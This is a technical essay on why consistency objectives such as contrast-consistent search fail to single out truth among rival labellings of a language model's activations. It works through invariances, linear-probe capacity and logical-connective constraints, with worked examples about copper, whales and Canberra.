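# Why Consistency Constraints Do Not Single Out Truth: Their Invariances and What Could Break Them

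## What it means for consistency to identify truth

Large language models now answer questions on almost any subject, including many that the person asking cannot check. One family of methods tries to get true answers in such cases without an answer key. These methods label many statements "true" or "false" at once and search for an assignment that obeys logical rules, such as that a statement and its negation get opposite labels, or that two incompatible answers are not both labelled true. Many false assignments obey the same rules. The rules determine how many and which ones, and much of this can be worked out on paper before training a model.

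### Answers without an answer key

Developers mostly train models on human judgement, either by having them imitate text that people wrote or by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out that neither method trains models directly for truth. A model trained to imitate may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They argue that larger models probably won't fix this, because the problem is the training objective rather than the model's ability. The problem of supervising models accurately on ever harder tasks is usually called scalable oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that must work out, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has violated.

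A smaller case comes from the forum LessWrong, where a contributor challenged readers in April 2026 to get correct Ancient Greek out of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing any Ancient Greek. The model got some of the accents wrong in a fill-in-the-blank exercise. It apparently had the knowledge, since it placed every accent correctly when it translated the same passage from English. The *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* reports a little over twenty submissions. Entrants typically asked the model to double-check its work, or generated many answers and asked it to pick the best. No attempt with Opus 4.6 succeeded. For some words the model never produced the right accents, so a vote among its answers would have returned a mistake. Its successor, Opus 4.7, solved the exercise on the first try with its reasoning mode on. That ended the contest, but left open how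 someone without Greek could have got the answer from the older model.

Consistency is attractive here because people can test for it without knowing the answers, even on questions far too hard for any human expert. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether that number is even or odd, but it is one or the other, so a method that labels both claims true must be wrong about one of them.

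Burns and colleagues supposed that models learn to represent whether a statement is true, because truth is useful for many tasks. They also supposed that truth has a logical structure that few other features inside a model are likely to share, so a search for anything with that structure has a good chance of finding truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations. Each question appears twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and the classifier is trained to give opposite, confident outputs for the two versions.

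Whether a model represents the truth of a given statement is an empirical question, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that CCS requires a model that can evaluate the statement and is actually doing so. The claim that few other features share truth's structure can be examined in a different way, by asking which other features would satisfy the same consistency constraints.

### Labellings, scores and ties

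Given a list of clear-cut statements, a *labelling* l gives each statement s a label l(s), which is 1 for true, 0 for false, or a number in between if the labels are probabilities. We call the correct labelling t.

A *consistency objective* J takes a labelling and returns a score J(l), with higher scores better. It computes the score only from how the labels relate to one another or to a model's expectations, never from known answers. (CCS uses a loss, where lower is better, but reversing the sign turns one into the other.) The best labellings are the ones that no other labelling beats:

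Best(J) = { l : J(l) ≥ J(m) for every labelling m }

J *identifies* truth when the true labelling t is the only best-scoring one, i.e. Best(J) = {t}. Otherwise, truth is *unidentified*. A *rival labelling* is any l ≠ t with J(l) ≥ J(t), so J identifies truth exactly when there are no rival labellings.

The term comes from statistics and econometrics. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) roughly asks whether we would know the quantity we are after if we knew everything that unlimited data of the given kind could reveal. For the standard parametric case, Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the common definition that a parameter is identifiable when different values of it always imply different distributions of the data. Lewbel gives the historical example of pig iron, where the data seemed to show buyers demanding more as the price rose. Philip Wright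 noticed in 1915 that shifts in demand had produced this pattern, so the data revealed the supply curve instead. More price and quantity records of the same kind would only have estimated the supply curve more precisely. Lewbel places identification before estimation because, without it, we cannot expect any estimator to converge on the right value. With consistency objectives, the unknown quantity is the true labelling, and the scores are the only evidence.

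The quickest way to show that an objective fails is to find a change to the labels that leaves its score alone. Let T be a rule that turns any labelling into a labelling. T is an *invariance* of J when

J(T(l)) = J(l) for every labelling l.

Suppose an invariance T moves the truth, so T(t) ≠ t. Then T(t) is a false labelling with the same score as the true one, so it is a rival and J does not identify truth. This holds for any model, search procedure or dataset size. We don't need to know t, as long as T moves every labelling that could be the truth. The *global flip*, which replaces each label l(s) with 1 − l(s), does this, because the only labelling it leaves unchanged is the one that assigns 0.5 to every s.

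Collecting more unlabelled statements does not help identify truth if the transformation T still preserves the score on the longer list. New statements can break an invariance if they introduce a rule that T violates. The improvement then comes from the rule rather than the number of statements, and applying the rule to a few well-chosen statements might have worked as well.

### Copper, whales and Canberra

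Three statements are enough to illustrate this. An imaginary person, Alice, thinks that whales are fish and that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

| Labelling | A: copper conducts electricity | B: whales are fish | C: Canberra is the capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Global flip | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the negations of A, B and C gives six statements, which can be labelled true or false in 2⁶ = 64 ways. We score each labelling by J, the number of pairs in which a statement and its negation get opposite labels. Eight labellings reach the top score of 3, because any labelling of A, B and C reaches it if each negation gets the opposite label. The true labelling is one of the eight, and so are the flip and Alice's view. Requiring the top score therefore rules out 56 labellings but leaves seven incorrect ones. With n statements and their negations,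 2ⁿ of the 4ⁿ labellings reach the top score. As n grows, this share shrinks towards zero, but the number of incorrect labellings that remain, 2ⁿ − 1, roughly doubles with each added statement.

Each rival here corresponds to an invariance. Swapping the labels within a pair never changes the count, so swapping any set of pairs preserves J. Swapping all three pairs turns truth into the global flip, and swapping the B and C pairs but not the copper pair turns it into Alice.

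Alice's labelling is a bigger problem than the flip. The flip is wrong about everything, so someone who suspects it can undo it by exchanging the words "true" and "false". Burns and colleagues encountered the flip with CCS, whose loss does not fix which side of the classifier means "yes". For their evaluation they took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires known answers, and they sketched a way to choose using conjunctions instead. Alice is right about copper and wrong about whales and Canberra, so exchanging the words would correct those two but make her wrong about copper. Her view is also logically possible, since Australia could have put its capital in Sydney.

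People can give consistent labels that are often wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), a search for labels that a model can predict from one another and that satisfy simple logical rules. In one test, five annotators saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and chose which the man had written. The logical rule was that ranking the first post above the second contradicts ranking the second above the first. The annotators never broke this rule, but they were right 60 percent of the time, while a model given correct labels as examples reached 80 percent. Their labels therefore satisfied the rule as well as the correct labels would.

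A rival to truth need not be an opinion that anyone holds. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann list properties, such as "true and commonly believed", that a classifier could track instead of truth while remaining coherent across negations. They conclude that coherence alone cannot guarantee that a method has found truth. That seems right, and the invariance argument shows why better optimisation would not provide that guarantee.

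### Truth, the model's belief and a character's belief

Alice's labels are consistent with each other because they are her beliefs, and people tend to keep their beliefs roughly consistent. If models have something like beliefs, the same may be true of them. A search for a consistent labelling might then find any of three different things: what is true, what the model believes, or what a person or character it is simulating believes.

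Suppose a model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia but correctly classifies whales as mammals. The labelling that matches its beliefs is (1,0,0), while the true labelling is (1,0,1). If the model is continuing a story narrated by Alice, the labelling that best predicts her next line is (1,1,0). All three satisfy the negation constraint, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Finding out the capital of Australia requires the true labelling, but checking whether the model is lying requires the one that matches its beliefs, since a sincere mistake is not a lie.

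An accurate labelling may not reflect what the model believes. *Still No Lie Detector* gives the example of a forecaster who predicts stock prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. All the information in the forecasts comes from the uncle, yet they are the opposite of what he thinks. A classifier trained on a model's activations could extract true answers in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose that a belief-like internal representation should be accurate and coherent, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output.

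Coherent beliefs can also be false. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney-disease screening and the hidden-role game Werewolf. They predicted a model's responses to some of the questions from a single number, its degree of belief, which they inferred from its responses to the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. This is decent evidence that such models behave as if they held beliefs, at least in those settings. But the inference uses only the model's own responses, so a model that was consistently wrong about a patient would fit the predictions just as well. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift as a model reasons, so a claim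 about what a model believes may need to specify which run of the model it refers to, and at what point.

The gap between a model and its characters can also be measured, with some caution. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical personas and read their activations with probes, small classifiers trained on statements labelled true or false. The test statements included falsehoods that the persona would have accepted, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether, which Darwin's contemporaries believed in. On a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning the larger model on in-character answers raised the readings for these falsehoods by only 0.05, although the model played its parts convincingly. Fine-tuning therefore changed what the model said far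 more than what it appeared to believe. Even so, falsehoods that the persona would have believed consistently scored higher than falsehoods on the same topics that the persona would have rejected, so the activations contained some trace of the character's opinions. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probes may track something related to belief instead, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

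Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, expect that future methods will still confuse a model's knowledge with the opinions of a believer it simulates. Those opinions also satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge, so adding more such properties to the objective may not rule them out. Researchers disagree about how many features of this kind a model has.

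### What an objective permits and what a run returns

Lack of identification is a property of the scores J assigns, and it does not determine which labelling a training run returns. That depends on things J leaves open, such as the random starting point, the wording of the prompt and the features that stand out most in the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues proved that classifiers for arbitrary features exist that achieve the best CCS score, but they did not prove that training finds these classifiers or that a probe of the usual simple form can express them.

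A method can return mostly true labels even though its objective does not identify truth. In the original experiments, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, against 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and adjusting for their bias towards one answer. A method can also satisfy its objective well while learning almost nothing about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on plain factual sentences and their negations, using the model LLaMA 30b. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible figure if the evaluator may pick the better of the two readings. Most of those probes had learned which sentences contained a negation.

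The loss was the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. A likely candidate is *salience*, meaning how readily a learning method picks up a feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets often contain nothing more salient than truth, which makes results on them too optimistic. None of the techniques they tried performed reliably well on datasets they built to include features more salient than truth.

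Repeating the search and keeping the best-scoring run does not help when different answers score equally well. Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss, which guards against runs that get stuck at a poor score. But if one run returns (1,0,1) and another returns (1,1,0) with the same loss, the loss gives no reason to keep the first.

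## Contrast-consistent search and the labellings that tie with truth

The CCS loss depends on only two numbers per question, so a few lines of algebra show which labellings have the same loss. It is harder to determine whether a linear probe, the kind people train in practice, can produce all of these labellings.

### From a question to a loss

CCS starts from N yes-no questions and turns each question qᵢ into a contrast pair of texts, xᵢ⁺ with the answer "yes" and xᵢ⁻ with the answer "no". Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, so Burns and colleagues used "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. CCS runs the language model on each text x and records the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). These activations give a point φ(x) in a d-dimensional space, where d is the number of activations recorded. CCS does not change the language model.

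The two points in a pair differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, since one text ends in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe that detected only the last word would give opposite, confident outputs on every pair. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "yes" texts and subtract that average, μ⁺, from each of them. They do the same separately for the "no" texts, whose average is μ⁻:

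uᵢ = φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺ and vᵢ = φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻

They also rescale the activations, which matters less.

The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one strictly between 0 and 1. Writing θ for the list of weights, the two outputs for a question are

p⁺ = σ(θ·uᵢ + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ·vᵢ + b)

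and training adjusts θ and b to minimise the average, over all questions, of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is the consistency term and the second is the confidence term. After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes. CCS answers "yes" if their average is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
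|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The consistency term rules out accepting both answers or rejecting both, but it is zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 on every text and so never chooses between them. The confidence term adds 0.25 to that probe's loss. It would not work alone either, because it is zero for a probe that rejects every answer. Together, the two terms are zero only when the outputs are 1 and 0, in either order. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so a trained probe can approach zero loss but not attain it. The last row shows the lowest loss a probe can achieve if it gives the same output for every text.

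The confidence term seems to do more than rule out the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one of the two terms removed. Average accuracy on five datasets ranged from 81 to 100 percent with only the confidence term, and from 60 to 70 percent with only the consistency term. They then blocked the 0.5 solution without the confidence term, by fixing the length of θ and discarding directions in which the data do not vary, but accuracy did not recover. They explain this by saying that a probe can most easily give confident outputs along directions in which activations vary a lot, so the confidence term pulls it towards the most prominent differences in the data. If that's right, the logical consistency term contributes less to the accuracy of CCS than the method's motivation suggests.

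### Any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues concerns an arbitrary feature h, meaning any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Whether the question has an even number of letters would do. Define a probe by

p⁺ = h(qᵢ) and p⁻ = 1 − h(qᵢ)

The outputs add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. No probe can have a lower loss. CCS bases its answer on the average ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, so this probe answers every question according to h.

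There are 2ᴺ ways to choose h for N questions, and all of them tie at zero loss. Here are the eight for the statements about copper, whales and Canberra, now asked as questions:

| Copper | Whales | Canberra | Description | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Truth | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Global flip | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Alice's view | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Alice's view flipped | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A model that is wrong only about Canberra | 2 |
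| 0 | 1 | 1 | The same model's view flipped | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | "Yes" to everything | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | "No" to everything | 1 |

These are the same eight labellings that tied when we counted the pairs with opposite labels. Some of them fit more than one description. For example, the labelling in the fourth row also matches whether the question mentions Australia.

### Turning one probe into another at equal loss

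Trained probes have losses above zero, so one could hope that truth has an advantage there. The second theorem rules this out for a slightly modified loss. It uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to a probe output a between 0 and 1:

a ⊕ h = (1 − a)h + (1 − h)a

This leaves a unchanged when h = 0 and replaces it with 1 − a when h = 1. If a probe outputs 0.9 for the "yes" text of a question and 0.2 for the "no" text, exclusive-or with 1 turns these into 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer.

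| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Average used for the answer | Consistency term | Original confidence term | Symmetrised confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the original confidence term, the total loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02, so this change is not an invariance of the original loss. The reason is that the original term only checks whether some output is close to 0 and ignores outputs close to 1. This biases outputs downwards, and it is also why the best constant output is 0.4 rather than something symmetric around 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want such a bias, and replace the term with

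min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With this symmetrised term, the loss in the example is 0.02 both before and after.

The general proof follows the same steps. Replacing each output p in a pair with 1 − p negates p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, which leaves its square unchanged. The four numbers in the symmetrised confidence term only change places, so their minimum stays the same. The average that determines the answer changes from m to 1 − m, which reverses the answer unless m is 0.5, a case the published proof doesn't cover. This is the exclusive-or lemma, and it applies to each question separately.

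For any probe with answers f and any target set of answers g, h = f ⊕ g is 1 on exactly the questions where f and g disagree. Applying exclusive-or with h reverses the probe's answers on those questions and leaves the others unchanged, which gives a probe with answers g and the same loss.

The original loss has an equivalent invariance, although the exclusive-or construction needs the symmetrised loss. If we exchange the two outputs of a pair, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.2 and 0.9, the original loss stays at 0.05 because neither of its terms depends on which output comes first. The average still goes from 0.85 to 0.15. So under either version, we can turn any probe into one for any other set of answers without changing the loss.

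### Can a linear probe express these labellings?

Both proofs set the outputs separately for each question. A linear probe has only d weights and a constant, so whether it can match those outputs depends mostly on how N compares with d.

Normalisation excludes two of the labellings. Because each group of texts has had its own average subtracted, the points u₁, …, u_N add up to zero, and so do v₁, …, v_N. CCS answers "yes" to question i when θ·(uᵢ − vᵢ) is positive. These N numbers also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive or all negative. A linear probe therefore can't answer "yes" to all or "no" to all of the questions used to compute the averages. In the copper example, this removes the last two rows of the table and leaves truth tied with five other labellings.

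The other labellings all remain available if d is at least 2N − 2 and the points are otherwise in general position, which here means that no linear equation holds among them beyond the two that normalisation creates. We can then choose θ so that the numbers θ·uᵢ take any values that add up to zero, and independently do the same for the numbers θ·vᵢ. Take a labelling that answers "yes" to k of the N questions, where k is neither 0 nor N, and choose θ so that

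θ·uᵢ = N − k if the label is 1, θ·uᵢ = −k if the label is 0, and θ·vᵢ = −θ·uᵢ

The k questions labelled 1 contribute k(N − k) to the sum and the others contribute −k(N − k), so the sum is zero, as required. With b = 0, the two outputs for each question add up to 1, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so the consistency term is zero. Scaling up θ pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, so the confidence term also approaches zero. The loss can therefore be made as close to zero as we like for every labelling except the two constant ones.

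For three questions, this requires four dimensions. The truth, (1,0,1), needs the values 1, −2 and 1 on the "yes" texts, and Alice's view, (1,1,0), needs 1, 1 and −2. Multiplying these values by 5 gives both labellings an average loss of about 0.00003. The two may need weights of different sizes in θ. A labelling that follows a direction in which the activations vary widely needs smaller weights, so training will probably reach it sooner. This makes the truth easier to find only if it is one of the prominent features.

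### The sizes people have used

Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from most datasets and trained on 60 percent of them, so N was 600. For COPA, a smaller dataset about causes and effects, N was 300. Every non-constant labelling is guaranteed to be reachable with a loss near zero if there are at least 1,198 dimensions for 600 questions, or 598 for 300. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) gives the dimension as 1,024 for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J, two of the models that Burns and colleagues tested. With one prompt per question, GPT-J has more than enough dimensions for 600 questions, while UnifiedQA has enough for COPA but slightly too few for 600 questions. UnifiedQA can still produce any non-constant set of answers to 600 questions, since that takes only N − 1 dimensions, though the loss may not be near zero.

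The main experiments used more data than this. Burns and colleagues trained on all the prompts for a dataset together, about nine on average, and normalised each prompt separately. That makes roughly 5,400 pairs, so the guarantee would require almost 10,800 dimensions. The argument above therefore does not show that every labelling was available in those experiments.

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on a single prompt with 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, and found that it often did well with very few, sometimes even with one. With eight pairs in general position, at least 254 of the 256 labellings can get a loss near zero, so the loss cannot have picked out the truth from among them. Burns and colleagues take the result as evidence that truth is easy to find in the models they tested. That seems fair, but it attributes the success to how prominent truth is in those models rather than to the consistency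 constraint. Such small datasets are not unusual in probing, where, as Schouten and Bloem point out, the number of samples can easily be smaller than the number of dimensions.

### What changes with many questions

A linear probe cannot produce every labelling when there are enough questions. Its answers depend on which side of a plane through the origin each difference uᵢ − vᵢ falls. In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how many ways such planes can divide N points in d dimensions. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives a version of the calculation in which planes can produce every division of points in general position when N is at most d, half of the divisions when N is 2d, and a share that tends to zero as N grows further.

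A small share can still be a very large number. According to a lemma in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013), planes can divide N points in d dimensions in at most

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

ways, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For 10,000 questions and 1,024 dimensions, this bound is about 2⁴⁷⁶⁰, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings. The real number is probably lower. Activations have a lot of structure, and points that are not in general position allow fewer divisions, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. Many of the remaining divisions would also have a high loss, because the count covers any set of answers a probe can give, however inconsistent or unconfident its outputs.

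So the reply to the theorems is partly right. Given many questions, a linear probe can't fit labels chosen by coin toss, so more data rules out arbitrary labellings. But it doesn't rule out labellings that follow a direction in the model's activations, because these get no harder to fit as questions are added. Such a direction can represent sentiment, topic or a character's opinion as well as truth.

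COPA seems to contain such a rival. Each question is about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem reformulated CCS so that it returns a ranked list of contrast-consistent directions instead of a single probe. On COPA, the top direction appeared to track whether the proposed answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70 percent accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 ordinary CCS probes.

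Transfer between datasets is some evidence that CCS does not usually learn arbitrary labels. When Burns and colleagues trained probes on Amazon reviews and tested them on their other datasets, average accuracy was 71.8 percent, slightly higher than when they trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had memorised arbitrary labels for the reviews would not transfer this well. But a probe could also transfer this well by tracking another feature present in all the datasets, such as what a well-informed person would say.

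### Why normalisation does not remove "banana"

In one test, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to both texts of half the contrast pairs and "Shed" to both texts of the others. At first sight, CCS should be unable to learn which word was added. A probe that simply detected the word would give the same output for both texts in a pair, and so have a high consistency loss. Normalisation, meanwhile, removes the difference between texts that answer "true" and texts that answer "false".

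A combination of the two features gets through. Suppose we write each feature as +1 or −1 and multiply them:

| Text ends in | Answer (true = +1) | Answer after normalisation | Added word (banana = +1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, banana | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| false, banana | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| true, shed | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| false, shed | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The product is exclusive-or in another notation. It is −1 when exactly one of "ends in banana" and "answers true" holds, and +1 otherwise. It averages zero among both the "true" texts and the "false" texts, so subtracting the averages leaves it unchanged. It has opposite signs in the two texts of every pair, as the consistency term requires. A probe that follows it labels the banana questions "yes" and the shed questions "no". If every question had "Banana" added, the product would equal the answer column, which gives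 the constant labelling, and normalisation would remove it.

Truth survives normalisation in the same way. The right answer to "Are whales fish?" is the same for both texts of the pair, and one text contains the answer yes and the other no, whatever the question. A text is true only if its answer matches the right one, so truth depends on the combination of the two. A stronger normalisation that removed all such combinations would therefore remove truth along with banana.

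A linear probe can't compute the product from the two original features alone. If we plot the four kinds of text as the corners of a square, corners with the same product are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The probe can therefore separate the texts by product only if the model represents the product along a separate direction, or if there are so few questions that incidental differences between them are enough to separate the texts.

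Models represent at least some of these combinations. Schouten and Bloem used statements about which country a city is in, with and without the word "not". In Llama-2-7b they found one direction for whether the statement was true, another for whether it would be true without the "not", and a third for whether "not" was present. The first is an exclusive-or combination of the other two, and it is obviously useful to a model. The combination involving bananas has no obvious use, but the linear probes of Farquhar and colleagues often picked up the added word, which suggests that models represent some useless combinations too.

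### Many accurate probes

Roger looked for ties among probes that CCS actually trains. He trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring the direction θ of each to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with correct labels reached at least 90 percent accuracy. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, accuracy fell from 92 percent for the first probe to 91 percent for the second, and only slightly over the remaining rounds. Combinations of these directions often worked well too. Roger concludes that identifying the direction that represents the model's beliefs would take at least 20 more bits of information, whereas Burns had hoped that a small number would be enough.

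The 20 directions may not give 20 different labellings, however. In a reply to Roger, Burns asked how many of them were functionally equivalent, meaning that they sort statements into true and false in roughly the same way. The accuracy figures can't settle this, because two probes that are right 92 and 91 percent of the time could disagree on as few as 1 percent of questions or as many as 17 percent. If they disagree mostly on the hard questions, the choice between them matters a great deal, because those are the questions for which people want a method that doesn't need labels.

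The 20 directions are not independent sources of information about truth, either. Roger subtracted the average activation of the false texts from that of the true texts, which requires knowing which texts are true, and removed the resulting single direction from the data. Both CCS and probes trained with correct labels then fell to chance accuracy.

Roger also found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets when the evaluator picked the better of the two readings. Part of CCS's accuracy on those datasets may therefore come from how the contrast pairs are built. Burns pointed out that going from 75 to 95 percent is still a fivefold reduction in errors, so training does improve accuracy.

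The loss on new questions was less impressive than the accuracy, and was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. The probes often confidently accepted both answers to a new question or rejected both, although they usually still ranked the right one higher. Roger attributes this to overfitting, which we would expect when a probe has enough weights to satisfy the constraint on its training questions without having found a feature that satisfies it elsewhere, and recommends more data or a stronger penalty on large weights. Burns replied that the distinction between training and test questions matters less for a method that needs no labels, since the questions we want answered can be part of the training set. That is true, but if the training set is small compared with the number of dimensions, the loss does not determine the labels of those questions.

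## What conjunction, implication and probability rules remove

Truth obeys many rules of logic besides the negation rule that CCS relies on. Adding these rules removes a great many false labellings, including the global flip in most cases, but it doesn't remove Alice's labelling.

### A fourth question

Suppose we add a fourth question to those about copper, whales and Canberra: is it true that copper conducts electricity and whales are fish? Four questions have 2⁴ = 16 sets of answers, and the negation rule allows all of them. The conjunction rule makes "A and B" true exactly when A and B are both true, so the first two answers determine the fourth, leaving 8 sets of answers.

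| Labelling | A: copper | B: whales are fish | C: Canberra | A and B | Obeys the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Global flip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Alice flipped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| A, B and C flipped, "A and B" worked out afresh | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The global flip violates the conjunction rule because it marks "copper conducts electricity and whales are fish" as true but "copper conducts electricity" as false. Alice satisfies the rule because she believes both halves of the conjunction and therefore the whole.

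The last row shows how little this achieves. Its answers about copper, whales and Canberra are wrong, just as they are under the global flip. Its answer to the fourth question is right only by accident, because the conjunction comes out false due to the copper claim rather than the whale claim.

### Which side means "true"

Burns and colleagues proposed conjunctions for a narrower purpose, to decide which of the two groups of statements produced by CCS is the true one. If the groups separate true statements from false ones, then for any two statements x and x′ from different groups, one is true and the other is false, so "x and x′" must be false and "x or x′" must be true. The group in which the probe puts the conjunction is then the false one. They present this as possible in principle, provided the model can handle conjunctions.

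The two statements have to differ in truth value. If both are true, so is their conjunction, and the flip labels all three false, which also obeys the rule. To see why, write l′ = 1 − l for the flipped labelling. If l obeys the conjunction rule, then

l′(x and y) = 1 − min(l(x), l(y)) = max(l′(x), l′(y))

The correct label for a conjunction is the smaller of its two parts' labels, and for a disjunction it is the larger. After a flip, "and" therefore follows the rule for "or". The two rules disagree only when x and y have different labels. Alice gives copper and whales the same label, so her flipped labels remain consistent in the table.

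This formula also shows that the proposal assumes we already know which word means "and". If we flip every label and also swap the words "and" and "or", all the rules for conjunction and disjunction still hold, a symmetry logicians call duality. Negation is its own dual, so no number of negations can settle which side is true. A conjunction can, but only if we know which word is which. This is a very small assumption for English test sentences, but it would be a serious one for somebody trying to discover both truth and the connectives from a model's activations, without relying on what any word means.

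The procedure works for any coherent view, not just for truth. Suppose the probe has learned the opinions of Alice, who believes that whales are fish and that Canberra is not the capital of Australia. It then puts "Whales are fish" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in different groups, and puts their conjunction in the same group as the Canberra statement. From this, the test correctly identifies the group that Alice rejects.

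Even a probe that tracks only wording can pass. A probe that answers "yes" unless the question mentions Australia agrees with Alice on all four questions, because a conjunction mentions Australia whenever either half does. It fails on a disjunction such as "Copper conducts electricity or Canberra is the capital of Australia", where it answers "no" because the sentence mentions Australia, even though it answers "yes" to the first half. Extra connectives probably help most against rivals like this one, which depend on a sentence's wording rather than on a view of the world.

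### Possible worlds

Statements are independent if every combination of true and false among them is logically possible. Once we label each of n independent statements true or false, the truth tables determine the label of every compound we can build from them with "not", "and", "or" and "if". There are 2ⁿ ways to label the n statements, and each extends to exactly one complete labelling that obeys the rules for these connectives. Philosophers call a complete description without contradictions a possible world, so the rules leave exactly 2ⁿ possible worlds, including the true one.

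Three basic statements yield 256 compounds that differ in meaning, or 128 pairs of a statement and its negation. The negation rule alone allows 2¹²⁸ labellings of these, about 3 × 10³⁸. The rules for all the connectives together allow only eight. These eight cover every way of labelling the basic statements about copper, whales and Canberra as true or false, so the rules don't restrict those labels at all.

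An invariance explains this. We can produce Alice's labelling of all 256 statements by swapping "whales are fish" with "whales are not fish" in every compound, doing the same with the Canberra statement and its negation, and then giving each original statement the truth value of its altered version. The swap turns every instance of a logical rule into another instance of the same rule, so a score that counts violations over all instances stays the same.

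A story or a set of opinions can satisfy the consistency rules without answering every question. If it contains no contradiction, it agrees with at least one possible world, and if it settles all but k of the basic statements, it agrees with 2ᵏ worlds. A consistent novel in which whales are fish therefore satisfies the rules as well as an encyclopedia does.

### Entailments and background axioms

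Real statements are often not independent. Adding "whales are mammals" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" to the three basic statements gives 32 combinations. Two background axioms, that no fish is a mammal and that Australia has only one capital, leave 18 of them. Alice's view is still among the 18, since it only requires her to deny that whales are mammals and accept that Sydney is the capital, which she already does.

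An axiom removes Alice only if it contradicts her, as "whales produce milk, and no fish does" would. But if "whales produce milk" is one more statement to label, Alice can deny that too. If we insist that it is true, we have used an anchor, a fact from outside the consistency objective. Any set of axioms that leaves a single world also uses an anchor, because it entails the answer to every question. Whoever wrote the axioms supplied those answers, perhaps without noticing. A mistaken axiom is worse than none. The axiom that all sea animals are fish would keep Alice and remove the truth, given that whales live in the sea.

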